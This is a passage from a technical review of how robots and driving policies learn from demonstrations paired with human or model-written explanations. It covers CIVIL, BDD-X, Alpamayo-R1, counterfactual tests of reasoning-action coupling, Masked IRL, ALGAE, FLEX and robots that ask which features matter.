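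Most of CIVIL's advantage came from picking up the cup, even though the cup always started in the same place. Plain cloning failed at this in about 13 of 27 attempts, compared with 4 for CIVIL. Dai and colleagues suggest both that clutter confused plain cloning and that the marker positions made CIVIL more precise. Their study cannot separate these explanations, because they placed the other objects randomly during both training and testing and never tested without them. If precision was the main reason, the minute of explaining mostly improved the robot's skill rather than reducing its causal confusion.

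The students also rated, on a seven-point scale, how intuitive the process was and how smoothly it fitted into the demonstrations. Both averages were significantly above the neutral score of 4, which shows that the students found explaining easy. The researchers had hypothesized that it would be as easy as demonstrating alone, but the result doesn't show this because they compared the ratings with 4 and not with ratings of ordinary demonstrations. Eight of the ten students had interacted with robots before, and people without that experience might find it harder to choose what to mark.

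### How data needs grow with the number of features

Dai and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why fewer features should mean fewer demonstrations. They consider ordinary least squares with *d* independent features and *N* training examples, and measure uncertainty about the learned weights by their entropy:

*h* ∝ *d* × ln(σ_ε² / (*N* σ_φ²))

Here σ_ε is the size of the random noise in the teacher's actions and σ_φ is the spread of each feature. CIVIL concludes that uncertainty grows linearly with *d* but shrinks only logarithmically with *N*, so the data needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

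This doesn't follow, because *d* multiplies the logarithm. If both σ values are 1 and *N* is 100, the formula gives −4.6*d*, so adding features lowers the entropy. This kind of entropy measures, on a logarithmic scale, the volume of the region that contains the plausible weights. Volumes in different numbers of dimensions are not comparable, just as square centimeters are not comparable with cubic centimeters.

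The error in the predicted action is a better measure. Each learned weight has a variance of σ_ε²/(*N*σ_φ²). Multiplying this by the feature's own variance, σ_φ², gives an expected squared error of σ_ε²/*N* per feature. With *d* features, the total is

*d* σ_ε² / *N*

To keep this error at a tenth of the variance of the teacher's noise, the learner needs about 10 examples per feature, or 50 examples for 5 features and 500 for 50. The exact number is slightly higher because this approximation assumes that *N* is much larger than *d*.

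Proportional growth is still a good reason to reduce the number of inputs. One of CIVIL's simulated camera images contains 120,000 numbers, while a block's position and orientation take six. But the formula can't predict how much a neural network would gain from fewer inputs, especially one already trained on other images, as CIVIL's encoder was.

### When the teacher leaves something out

CIVIL relies on the teacher to identify everything that matters. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that people may forget an essential object or mention an irrelevant one, and suggest that the robot could prompt them during teaching.

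Forgetting a relevant object is usually a worse mistake than mentioning an irrelevant one. If a teacher demonstrating the sliding task marks the drawer and the door but never mentions the light bulb, CIVIL blacks out the bulb in every training image, and the policy cannot tell whether to open the drawer or move the door. More demonstrations would not help, because CIVIL would black out the bulb in those too. Plain cloning could have learned that the bulb matters. Mentioning an irrelevant object only leaves it visible, as it would be in plain cloning, although putting a marker on it also forces the features to include its position.

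The teacher's words have a limited role too. In the user study, a program matched them to descriptions the researchers had prepared for every object in the scene, so "black Keurig" became "black coffee maker". The system discards the rest of what the teacher says, such as "place carefully under". If the teacher says "look at the light", the system still has to infer from the demonstrated actions that the light's color matters and what to do when it changes.

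## Written reasons for driving decisions

Unlike CIVIL, several driving datasets keep the teacher's whole sentence, such as "the car slows down because the light is red", and so preserve the link between the light's color and the action. But the person or program that wrote the sentence was usually not the driver.

### Reasons from people who watched the video

The best-known collection of written driving explanations is BDD-X, which Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues built in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018) from 6,984 dashboard-camera videos of about 40 seconds each, 77 hours in total. They hired workers who knew US driving rules through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and asked them to imagine they were driving instructors. For each action, a worker entered the start and end times, what the driver did and, separately, why. This produced over 26,000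 entries. *X-Blocks* (2026), a study of how people word driving explanations, still uses them.

At first, these reasons had no influence on the driving. Kim and colleagues trained one network to predict the car's acceleration and changes of course, then froze it and trained a second network to write the explanations. The annotators' reasons therefore couldn't correct the driving network. If it relied on a misleading cue, a good explanation could at best reveal the problem. An extra loss, the same KL divergence as in CGL, trained the writing network to attend to the same places as the driving network, but this did little for the explanations. Human judges accepted 66.0% of 250 explanations with the loss and 64.0% without it, a difference of five explanations.

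### Advice that reaches the steering

*Grounding Human-to-Vehicle Advice for Self-driving Vehicles* (Kim, Misu and colleagues, 2019) used the text in driving. Its dataset, HAD, has 5,675 clips of about 20 seconds each, 32 hours in total. Annotators again took the part of a driving instructor and wrote 25,549 descriptions of what the driver was doing and 20,080 of what the driver should pay attention to. The researchers turned the action descriptions into commands, such as "Go straight and stop at an intersection", and had a second annotator proofread the text.

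The driving network converts the advice into a list of numbers and multiplies its visual features by them. Passengers will not always give advice, so the researchers also trained the network without it. They added a loss that pulls the network's attention without advice toward its attention with advice. The table gives median errors in predicting the human driver's speed and steering angle:

| Advice in training | Advice in testing | Speed error (km/h) | Steering error (degrees) |
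|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3.98 | 3.92 |
| What to do | Yes | 4.25 | 3.53 |
| What to notice | Yes | 3.28 | 3.78 |
| What to notice | None | 3.55 | 4.01 |
| What to notice, plus attention loss | None | 3.36 | 3.96 |

The results with advice at test time are hard to interpret because annotators had watched the whole clip, so advice such as "Stop at an intersection" tells the network what the driver is about to do. The tests without advice avoid this problem. In those tests, training with advice and the attention loss lowered the speed error by 16%, which is most of the improvement seen with advice, and left the steering error about the same.

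Kim, Moon and colleagues (2020), in *Advisable Learning for Self-driving Vehicles by Internalizing Observation-to-Action Rules*, had the policy write the text itself. It learns from BDD-X in three parts:

1. One network learns from the annotators' reasons to write an observation, such as "the light is red".
2. Another learns from the observations and action descriptions to turn this into a command, such as "the car is stopped".
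3. The driving network receives the command along with the image and predicts the car's path for the next three seconds.

Adding the language parts reduced the median path error from 1.35 to 0.81 meters when the policy also received the car's speed, but only from 2.28 to 2.14 meters when it did not. The full model attended more to roads and cars, and less to buildings and sky, than an earlier model did. However, it also used image-processing networks that had already learned to outline road objects, so the written reasons may not have caused this difference.

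The researchers also tested the policy in the CARLA simulator, where it failed to stop at red lights in heavy rain and at stop markings on the road. Telling it "the light is red" or "there is a stop sign" reduced these failures. The text therefore influenced the driving somewhat, at least when it supplied a fact that the policy had missed.

### The Chain of Causation data

Policies that write a reason before they act have since become common. One prominent example, the VLA policy in NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), learned from 700,000 video segments with written reasons, which NVIDIA calls the Chain of Causation. NVIDIA's researchers objected that earlier datasets used vague phrases such as "be cautious" and cited events that had not yet happened when the driver acted. Annotators who watch a whole video can easily make the second mistake.

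NVIDIA's procedure separates the time before a decision from the time after it:

1. Find a moment when the car is about to change its behavior. For most types of event, this is half a second before it starts to brake, accelerate or move sideways.
2. Show the annotator only the two seconds before that moment, and have them list anything that could affect the decision, such as a pedestrian or the state of a traffic light.
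3. Show the next six seconds. The annotator picks what the driver did from a fixed list, with at most one choice for speed and one for direction.
4. Have the annotator write a sentence that links the decision to causes listed in step 2, along with any route instruction or traffic rule that applies.

If nothing visible explains the decision, the annotator marks the cause as unobserved. A second annotator checks each example, and experienced auditors review 10% to 20% of them.

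People wrote or checked only about a tenth of the data. Models such as GPT-5 labeled the rest by a similar procedure, and the reported driving gains come from policies trained on these automatic labels. If a person needed three minutes to write and check each reason, this split would cut the human work from 35,000 hours for all 700,000 segments to 3,500 hours for 70,000.

The two-second limit rules out causes from the future, but it does not determine which visible object caused the decision. Suppose a driver slows for a cyclist while the car ahead also slows. Both are visible in time, and either would explain the braking. Under NVIDIA's rules, labelers favor the most immediate cause. This makes the labels consistent, but they may not match what the driver was thinking. The labeler also knows what the driver did next and, like the vision-language model in AutoFocus-IL, can choose whatever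 best justifies that action.

### What the reasons added to driving

NVIDIA trained three kinds of otherwise similar policies. The first output only a path, the second named simple maneuvers such as "steer left" before the path, and the third wrote a full reason before the path. Each policy proposed six paths, and the error is the distance between the human driver's path and the closest of the six, averaged over about six seconds. The number of parameters measures the network's size.

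| Test | Path only | Maneuvers named | Reasons written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary drives, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.971 m | 0.988 m | 0.955 m |
| Same, with the route supplied | 0.834 m | 0.821 m | 0.794 m |
| Ordinary drives, 3 billion parameters | 0.976 m | 0.927 m | 0.908 m |
| Difficult drives, 0.5 billion, route supplied | 0.994 m | 0.928 m | 0.868 m |

On the difficult drives, naming maneuvers lowered the error from 0.994 to 0.928 meters, and writing reasons lowered it to 0.868. Naming maneuvers alone therefore gave about half of the 13% improvement. For the larger network on ordinary drives, it gave nearly three quarters. Much of the benefit seems to come from naming the maneuver, with a smaller amount from adding the reason.

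NVIDIA also let the policies drive in 75 difficult scenarios in a simulator that reconstructs recorded streets. The policy with reasons left the road in 11% of them, compared with 17% for the path-only policy. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, which *Alpamayo-R1* presents as a 25% reduction. The difference is about one scenario out of 75, and the margins of error are two to three percentage points.

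The policy needs no human text after training, but it must generate its own reason before each new path. The whole process takes 99 milliseconds.

### Plausible reasons and true ones

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the BDD-X reasons are rationalizations by observers. To measure agreement, they had two workers annotate 998 of the videos. When both workers described an action identically, their reasons scored 201 on CIDEr, a measure of similar wording. A reason taken from a different video with the same action still scored 137, so much of the agreement reflects what people usually write about an action, such as stopping, rather than what they noticed in that scene. Two observers can also agree on a reason the driver did not have.

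Getting reasons from the drivers themselves is harder. *Textual Explanations for Automated Commentary Driving* (2023) describes SAX, a dataset of 9.5 hours of driving in London with the driver's live spoken commentary. Its labels combine this commentary with annotators' judgments. *NARRATE* (2026), another dataset for driving explanations, was recorded in Australia.

Drivers who explain their decisions while driving have less time to forget or invent a reason, but the reason they give may still be wrong. A driver may brake for a cyclist at the edge of their vision and then mention the red light, because that is the obvious reason to brake. Researchers could test this by repeating the scene in a simulator without the red light and seeing whether the same driver still brakes. Recordings of real drives do not allow this test, so they cannot show whether a driver's stated reason was the real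 one.

Reasons written by models have a similar problem. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to map which objects affected the car in 3,189 driving samples. Human reviewers corrected 46% of the maps. Nine in ten corrections changed an object's causal status, most often because the model had listed an irrelevant object as a cause.

Reviewers found far fewer errors in DriveMind, a dataset of about 50,000 driving samples with reasons written by GPT-4.1. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) report in *More Than Meets the Eye?* that only 2 of roughly 5,000 reviewed samples needed rewriting. GPT-4.1 had accurate data about the scene and the driver's future path, which probably helped. Each CausalDriveBench map also contains many separate judgments, so reviewers have more to correct. Still, a reviewer who checks whether an explanation is logical may accept one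 that names the wrong cause.

### Changing the reason to see whether the path changes

Even a correct reason is of little use if the policy acts on something else. When NVIDIA used reinforcement learning to reward reasons only for resembling the labels, their quality score rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the share that matched the planned movement fell from 62% to 53%. Adding a reward for matching the movement raised that share to 85% and reduced the path error.

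A match does not show that the reason influenced the path, because the policy may have derived both from the image. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested this by editing the text that four policies had written and having them plan again from the same images. They measured

effect = (path change after the edit) − (path change after a harmless paraphrase)

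The subtraction removes changes that come from new wording alone. The researchers also blanked the cameras for comparison. The table gives the average change in meters for each policy, including AutoVLA on two datasets:

| Policy and dataset | Text deleted | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2.37 |
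| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to missing text than to text with a different meaning. Alpamayo-1.5, NVIDIA's 2026 successor to Alpamayo-R1, responded to all three changes in meaning, up to a fifth as strongly as it did to blank cameras. Unlike the released version of Alpamayo-R1 that Manalu and colleagues tested, Alpamayo-1.5 was trained with reinforcement learning, which may have strengthened the link between text and path.

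But deleting Alpamayo-1.5's reason changed its path barely more than paraphrasing it did. Although a false reason can push this policy off course, its own reason seems to add little to what it gets from the images.

A policy is sometimes right to respond only slightly to a false reason. If someone changes "stop for the pedestrian" to "the path is clear" while the pedestrian is still in view, a safe policy should stop anyway. The edits therefore cannot show whether a policy ignores its text or checks the text against the images and overrules it.

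Manalu and colleagues therefore also compared unedited reasons with the paths that followed. When AutoVLA's text mentioned moving left or right, its path ended on that side in 187 of 202 cases on DriveLM. The path matched the text in only 71 of 155 cases for Alpamayo-1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1, both close to chance.

This test may be unfair to the Alpamayo policies. Their reasons often describe a small, temporary shift within the lane, and on a road that bends left, a car that briefly moves right will still end up on the left. AutoVLA also receives driving instructions, which could determine both its text and its path. This could explain why the two often agree even though AutoVLA responds only weakly to edited text.

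Chembu and colleagues also replaced the written reasons of several policies and found that Alpamayo-1.5's path did not change. They tested only one scene, so this does not contradict an average change of about half a meter over 349 driving events. Across 13 models, they found almost no correlation (−0.1) between errors in planned paths and accuracy on questions about causes, but with so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5.

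### Changing the scene

Manalu and colleagues also used an image-editing model to remove the object that a policy had named as its reason from the camera images, along with the object's shadows and reflections, and then ran the policy again. They removed 157 objects named by Alpamayo-1.5, 164 by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 by AutoVLA. The new reasons no longer mentioned the removed object, but the new paths did not always follow the new reasons. The paper gives examples of this mismatch but no rate.

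The policies' explanations stopped mentioning removed objects, which is encouraging but does not show that the policies had acted on those objects. A better test for causal confusion would be to remove objects that the explanation did *not* mention. If a policy's explanation cites a red light as the reason for stopping, but the policy drives on when a parked van is removed, it was relying on the van.

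None of these studies added a misleading cue to the training drives and then changed it. NVIDIA measured driving quality, and the irrelevant objects in CausalDriveBench were already in the recorded scenes. How much confounding lowers the performance of policies trained on written reasons is therefore unknown.

The closest evidence concerns a natural shortcut, relying on the car's own recent movement, which also causes the copycat problem. Song and colleagues trained driving policies on DriveMind, varying whether the data included reasons, images, or text giving the car's current state, past movement and navigation goal. Removing the reasons changed the planning scores only slightly, while removing the text about the car and its route lowered them a lot. A policy trained on that text alone matched or beat one trained on all three.

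They also propose a quick check for existing policies, which involves slightly altering the numbers for the car's speed or past positions and measuring how much the planning score falls. A large fall suggests that the policy relies on these numbers as a shortcut. Some sensitivity is appropriate, however, because a faster car needs to brake earlier.

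## Sentences that tell a reward learner what to ignore

Policies trained on the driving datasets predict an action or a path. A robot can instead learn a reward function, which scores states, and then choose the path with the highest total score. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers this function from demonstrations by looking for scores that make the demonstrated paths likely choices. A learned reward can still be useful after someone rearranges the objects on a table, but only if it scores the things the user cares about.

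### One path, two reward functions

Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, describe a robot arm that carries coffee across a table for a user who says "Stay away from my laptop". Suppose the laptop is near the edge of the table, and the user guides the arm along a curve that keeps the cup clear of both. Measure distances in units of 10 cm and consider rewards of the form

score = *a* × distance from laptop + *b* × distance from edge

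The demonstrated path stays 3 units from both, and the shortest path would come within 1 unit of both. Later, someone moves the laptop to the middle of the table, and the robot has to pass close to either the edge or the laptop:

| Reward | Demonstrated path | Shortest path | New scene, close to edge | New scene, close to laptop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop only (*a* = 1, *b* = 0) | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
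| Edge only (*a* = 0, *b* = 1) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Half each | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

A common form of IRL assumes that people choose each path with probability proportional to *e* raised to its score. If these two paths were the only options, all three rewards would give the demonstrated path a probability of *e*³/(*e*³ + *e*¹), or 88%. The demonstration constrains only *a* + *b*, which leaves the same kind of ambiguity as the cup and bowl demonstrations. In the new scene, the first two rewards give different paths the highest score.

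If the learner treats everything the user did not mention as irrelevant, the sentence implies that *b* is zero, and the robot passes close to the edge.

### Narrated demonstrations

*Reward Learning from Narrated Demonstrations* (Tung, Harley and Fragkiadaki, 2018) presents an early method that used speech to learn rewards. Teachers wore a head-mounted camera and microphone and described their actions as they moved household objects. For a sentence such as "the coke can is on top of the book", a program finds the two named objects in the picture. It passes only their positions and sizes to a network that scores how well their arrangement fits the words, so the rest of the picture does not affect the score.

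The network learned from about 10 minutes of video to score the last frames of each demonstration higher than the first frames. The same two objects appear in both sets of frames, so only their arrangement can explain the difference. Accuracy at recognizing "in", "behind", "left" and "right" rose from 51%, about chance, to 92%. In simulation, an arm trained on these scores put familiar objects into containers in 88% of attempts, compared with 96% for an arm trained on hand-written scores. With unfamiliar objects, the rates were 50% and 78%, respectively.

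### Masked IRL

Tung and colleagues' sentences describe a goal, while Hwang and colleagues use sentences about how the robot should move. The robot receives the scene as 19 numbers, which give the position and orientation of its gripper, the positions of a person and a laptop, and the height of the table. GPT-4o, a language model, reads each sentence and produces a mask, a list that marks each of the 19 numbers as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0).

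During training, a program adds random noise to one irrelevant number at a time and penalizes any change in the reward:

*L*_mask = average over demonstrations of Σ_s Σ_j (1 − *m*_j) |*r*(*s*⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − *r*(*s* | ℓ)|

Here *m*_j is the mask for number *j*, ℓ is the sentence, and *s*⁽ʲ⁾ is state *s* with noise added to number *j*. Suppose a state's reward falls from 5 to 4.6 when the program shifts the person's recorded position. If the mask marks that position as irrelevant, the change adds 0.4 to the loss. Shifting the laptop adds nothing to the loss, however much the reward changes, because the mask marks the laptop's position as relevant. EXPAND similarly penalizes a game-playing program when blurring the unmarked parts of an image changes the program's ratings.

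The full training loss is

*L* = *L*_IRL + λ *L*_mask

where *L*_IRL is lower when the reward makes the demonstrated paths more probable, and λ is 10 in simulation and 1 for the physical robot. The reward network also receives the sentence itself, so one network can serve users with different preferences. After training, it needs a sentence to know what the current user wants, but no mask.

Because the mask applies to raw numbers, it could not rule out the table edge in the example above. If the table never moves, the network can work out the distance to the edge from the gripper's position alone, and the mask has to keep that position because the distance to the laptop depends on it. The mask is better at excluding objects that have their own entries in the list, such as the person. According to MIT AeroAstro's *LLMs help robots understand vague instructions and focus on key details*, the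 researchers plan to add cameras, which would let the robot take in more of the scene.

### Performance with clear sentences

In simulation, the arm carried a mug past a table, a laptop and a person. Each simulated user gave a weight of +1, −1 or 0 to each of five features: distance from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and the mug's orientation. This allows 3⁵ − 1 = 242 preferences. The researchers trained on 40 of them, then briefly continued training on 30 new ones. They measured how often the learned reward gave the better of two paths a higher score, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

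One baseline, LC-RL, received the same sentences as input but did not use masks. A second baseline replaced the irrelevant numbers with zeros instead of penalizing their use. Masked IRL picked the better path up to 15% more often than earlier methods that used language. LC-RL needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to match Masked IRL, for example about 24 per preference instead of five.

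Zeroing worked well with perfect masks but poorly with masks from GPT-4o. Hwang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o sometimes marked a relevant number as irrelevant, and zeroing then removed it completely. CIVIL could lose relevant information in the same way, because it blacks out everything the teacher did not name.

For the physical robot, two experts guided the arm by hand through 1,200 demonstrations, 24 for each of 50 preferences. The researchers then used each learned reward to choose among recorded paths for preferences not seen in training. They measured regret, the true reward lost by not choosing the best path. With masks from GPT-4o, Masked IRL's regret was 44.8% lower than LC-RL's, and with perfect masks it was 59.4% lower. A new user would therefore need to supply only a sentence, but experts would first have to give many demonstrations.

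Masked IRL's rewards also varied less when noise was added to the irrelevant numbers. This directly tests whether the reward ignores those numbers, but the masking loss trains the network for almost exactly this test, so the result is unsurprising. The regret result is better evidence that the robot would choose better paths. Neither experiment included a cue that accompanied the right path in training and changed afterwards, so how much performance would drop under confounding is unknown.

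Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and Bobu describe an earlier version in *Masked Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Language Conditioned Reward Learning*. With a separate reward network for each preference, masking helped most when only one of the five features mattered. The gain shrank as more features mattered, leaving less for the mask to remove.

### Vague sentences

People often leave out the object ("Stay away") or what to do about it ("Table"). To fill in what's missing, Masked IRL gives GPT-5 the sentence, the demonstration and the shortest path between the demonstration's start and end points. If the demonstrated path rises well above the table, GPT-5 changes "Stay away" to "Stay away from the table". GPT-4o then makes the mask from the clarified sentence.

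Hwang and colleagues tested this on six preferences, each about staying close to or away from one object. The clarified sentences included the right one 76.4% of the time. They also measured errors in the masks:

| Sentence | Share of marked numbers that were relevant | Share of relevant numbers that were marked |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 78.9% | 100.0% |
| Vague | 53.1% | 91.0% |
| Vague, then clarified | 70.5% | 88.2% |

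With a vague sentence, nearly half of the numbers GPT-4o marked were irrelevant. Clarifying the sentence removed many of these, but GPT-4o also missed a few more of the relevant ones. (According to the paper, clarification improved every measure, but its own figures show a drop in the share of relevant numbers marked.) The loss makes sense, because a wrong guess about the object leads to a confident mask for the wrong object.

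On new preferences, Masked IRL with clarified sentences picked the better path 21.4% more often than LC-RL with vague ones. This figure combines the benefits of masks and clarification. It is somewhat optimistic because the researchers ran the clarification five times and trained on the most accurate set, which a real user's robot could not identify. In the earlier version, the reward picked the better path only 63.1% of the time when the sentences were vague.

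Clarifying an ambiguous instruction also requires a demonstration that distinguishes between its possible meanings. If the path avoids two objects, the prompt tells GPT-5 to return a command for each. In the laptop and edge example, "Stay away" would therefore produce two commands, one of which may be wrong for the user.

### ALGAE

Masked IRL starts with a fixed list of numbers and removes the irrelevant ones. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, start with too few features and add more. Their method, ALGAE, repeats these steps:

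1. Fit weights to the current features, using the same kind of IRL.
2. Find the path that this reward scores highest.
3. Give a language model the demonstration, this path and a description of the task, and ask for the one feature that best explains the difference.
4. Have the language model write code that calculates the feature, and add it to the list.
5. Refit the weights. Stop if the robot's new path is close enough to the demonstration, and otherwise repeat.

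The user supplies demonstrations and a general description of the task, but does not have to say what matters. The language model supplies that information from its prior about what people usually care about.

Peng and colleagues tested ALGAE in three small grid worlds and on four tasks with a simulated arm carrying coffee. They then moved either the goal or the relevant object. The table gives average scores, calculated from the results for each task, on a scale from 0 for the worst path to 1 for the best:

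| Method | Grid, new goal | Grid, moved object | Arm, new goal | Arm, moved object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALGAE | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| All features proposed at once | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Features and weights from the language model | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Reward learned from raw numbers | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Random path | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.37 |

Learning from the raw numbers was no better than choosing a path at random, which shows how little a few demonstrations constrain a flexible reward. Asking the language model for all the features at once helped, but it proposed many irrelevant ones. ALGAE avoided most of these by adding a feature only when the existing ones didn't explain the demonstration. In the task of keeping the cup away from a person, ALGAE lost its advantage and did about as well as the version whose weights also came from the language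 model (0.66 against 0.67 with a new goal, 0.53 for both with a moved object).

ALGAE also did better than that version on a four-legged Spot robot with an arm, using three demonstrations per task. The gap was wider than in simulation because the cluttered room led the language model to suggest more irrelevant features.

ALGAE had some help in simulation because its stopping rule compared the two paths using the true features, which a real robot would not have. Peng and colleagues suggest that a user could instead judge whether the robot's behavior is right. But a user who saw the robot avoid both the laptop and the edge would approve of its behavior under either reward, so this check would not reveal the wrong one.

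### Editing features in three ways

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) tests ALGAE against a method called FLEX and reports better results with FLEX. When a user corrects the robot with a sentence, FLEX can add a feature, make an existing one more general, or remove one, whereas ALGAE can only add features. After "Don't burn yourself on the stove", for example, FLEX might add the distance to the stove, broaden this to all heat sources, and remove the distance to the fridge.

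In a grid world, FLEX and ALGAE both scored 1.00 when the robot only had to add a feature. When it only had to generalize one, FLEX scored 0.91 and ALGAE 0.59. When it had to perform all three of FLEX's operations, the scores were 0.99 and 0.69. The researchers built these scenarios around those operations, so the result mainly shows that adding features is not enough. In longer tests with a simulated arm, ALGAE's performance declined as corrections accumulated, because it could not drop features that had become misleading.

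Twelve people then typed corrections for both methods. They rated FLEX significantly higher for performing the task, understanding what they meant and leaving the rest of the robot's behavior unchanged. But the researchers had assigned the preferences, so the participants were not teaching the robot what they wanted.

In tests of single edits, FLEX made errors in 8.6% of additions, 5.7% of generalizations and 3.8% of removals. If these errors are independent, about 17% of corrections would contain an error, and a series of five would have a 61% chance of containing one. A later correction can repair an error, but only if the user notices it.

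Language models also contribute to reward learning in other ways. *ELEMENTAL* adds images of the demonstrations and, like ALGAE, uses IRL to weight the features. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to search for a whole reward function, written as code, that explains an expert's demonstrations.

### When the sentence omits something that matters

Suppose the user wants the robot to avoid both the laptop and the person but mentions only the laptop. Masked IRL then treats the person's position as irrelevant and penalizes any reward that uses it. The demonstrations still contain evidence that the person matters, but it may not be enough to overcome the penalty.

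A rough calculation suggests that it often can't. Assume a reward that grows in proportion to the distance from the person, and a demonstrated path that stays 0.5 m farther away than the only alternative. As the weight on this distance rises from zero, each unit initially improves the fit by 0.25 per time step, half the difference between the paths. If the added noise changes the distance by 0.3 m on average, the same unit adds a penalty of 10 × 0.3 = 3 in simulation, where λ = 10, so the weight stays at zero however many demonstrations the user gives. With the physical robot's setting of λ = 1, the penalty is 0.3, close to the improvement of 0.25.

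Masked IRL's network is more flexible than this, and it performed much better with GPT-4o's imperfect masks than zeroing did. But the sentences in the main simulation described the user's full preference, so the errors in the masks came from the language model. Hwang and colleagues did not test users who forget to mention part of their preference. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* points out that people may find their preferences hard to describe or have too many to list, so omissions are likely to be common.

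The FLEX study shows how an omission can stay hidden. In one sequence, a phone lies in the same place as a laptop, but the robot has learned to avoid only the laptop. Its path looks right, and the user says, "Good, don't spill on my laptop." The error appears only when someone removes the laptop and the robot carries coffee over the phone.

### When the sentence names an object but not what matters about it

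"Stay away from my laptop" leaves it unclear whether the robot should keep its distance sideways or may pass high above. Hwang and colleagues address this in their prompt for clarifying sentences, where they explain that people usually mean horizontal distance from a laptop, because it is low, but vertical distance from a table. This works for their scene, but the researchers supplied the information themselves, and a new kind of object might need a new rule.

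The sentence also doesn't specify how widely it applies. The user may care about this laptop, all electronics or anything that water can damage. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) has a language model infer the purpose from demonstrations and uses it to decide which new objects to treat like those in the demonstrations. This predicted users' preferences better than grouping objects by appearance or name. But Amin and colleagues acknowledge that language models vary unpredictably in how general a purpose they infer. A paintbrush with a metal handle could belong with art supplies or with metal objects, and the wrong choice makes the robot pursue the wrong objects.

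A mask also cannot represent how strongly something matters. FLEX uses "Stay *even further* away from the laptop" only to identify the laptop and ignores "even further". *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines a spoken sentence with a physical correction, such as a turn of the steering wheel. One language model call produces a mask, and a second estimates how much each weight should change.

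In a simulated arm task, the error in the learned weights was 0.102 with physical corrections alone, 0.100 with the mask added and 0.044 with the full method. In a driving scene with a traffic cone and a puddle, the errors were 0.594, 0.303 and 0.076. Telling the learner what to ignore nearly halved the error in the driving scene but barely changed it in the arm task, while adding the estimated change in weights reduced the error in both. Processing each correction took about three to six seconds, which is slow for driving.

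### When the user wants something unusual

When a user's explanation is ambiguous, language models fill in common preferences. If a demonstrated path avoids both a laptop and the table edge and the user says only "Careful!", a language model would probably interpret this as a warning about the laptop, because spilled coffee ruins electronics. But a user whose toddler grabs things from the table may mean the edge. Peng and colleagues write that ALGAE works only when the preferences the language model predicts match the user's, and the FLEX study reports that its method breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences.

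None of these studies measured how often this happens. Hwang and colleagues could have provided some evidence, because their six vague preferences include keeping the coffee close to the laptop as well as away from it. If GPT-5 relies mainly on what people usually want, it should be less accurate on the first preference than on the second, but they report only its average accuracy, 76.4%. A demonstration that clearly moves toward the laptop can override the expectation that the user wants the coffee kept away from it. When the path fits both an ordinary reason and an unusual one, the robot needs more information from the user. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that asks questions to direct the demonstrator's attention to the features it is still unsure about.

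## Asking people which features matter

A robot can also ask the person who gave a demonstration which features mattered. This works only if the answers are reliable and the robot asks about the right features.

### Three kinds of question

Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, distinguish three kinds of question that a robot can ask its teacher:

- A **label query** asks for a judgment. The robot pours cereal and asks whether that was right.
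- A **demonstration query** asks the teacher to show the task from a situation the robot has chosen.
- A **feature query** asks about one aspect of the task in general, such as whether a bottle has to start at a certain angle.

When a robot asks a person which features matter, the answer applies to every case. A label or a new demonstration covers only one case, and the robot still has to infer why the person chose that label or action. The expert queries of de Haan and colleagues have the same limit.

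Feature queries come from text classification, where the features are words. In *Active Learning with Feedback on Features and Instances*, Raghavan, Madani and Jones (2006) added people's judgments about features to the usual labels on documents. In *InterActive Feature Selection*, Raghavan et al. report that judging features took about a fifth of the time needed to label documents. People identified 65% of the most relevant features.

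Cakmak and Thomaz studied which questions people ask when they are the learners. They showed 12 participants two videos of each of four tasks, such as stacking paper shapes like a sandwich. Each participant asked about 41 questions in 25 minutes. Feature queries made up 82% of the questions, label queries 14% and demonstration queries 4%, and most questions were yes-or-no. However, participants could replay the videos, which may have reduced their need for more demonstrations. The researchers had also told them not to ask what the tasks were for.

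In a second experiment, 18 people taught a humanoid robot called Simon three kitchen skills and answered two scripted questions of each kind. Thirteen thought feature queries were the smartest. Ten found label queries the easiest to answer and five chose feature queries, but the differences in ease were not significant.

| Query | Time to ask | Time to answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 14.1 s | 3.3 s | 17.4 s |
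| Demonstration | 7.4 s | 24.1 s | 31.4 s |
| Feature | 9.6 s | 7.2 s | 16.7 s |

Some participants misunderstood the feature queries, and the experimenter had to repeat them. Excluding those cases, answers took 4.1 seconds on average. One participant could not answer yes or no when asked whether the robot could pour from different heights, because "it depended". Each type of question was also paired with a different skill, so the skills may explain some of the differences between question types.

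### What ten answers can settle

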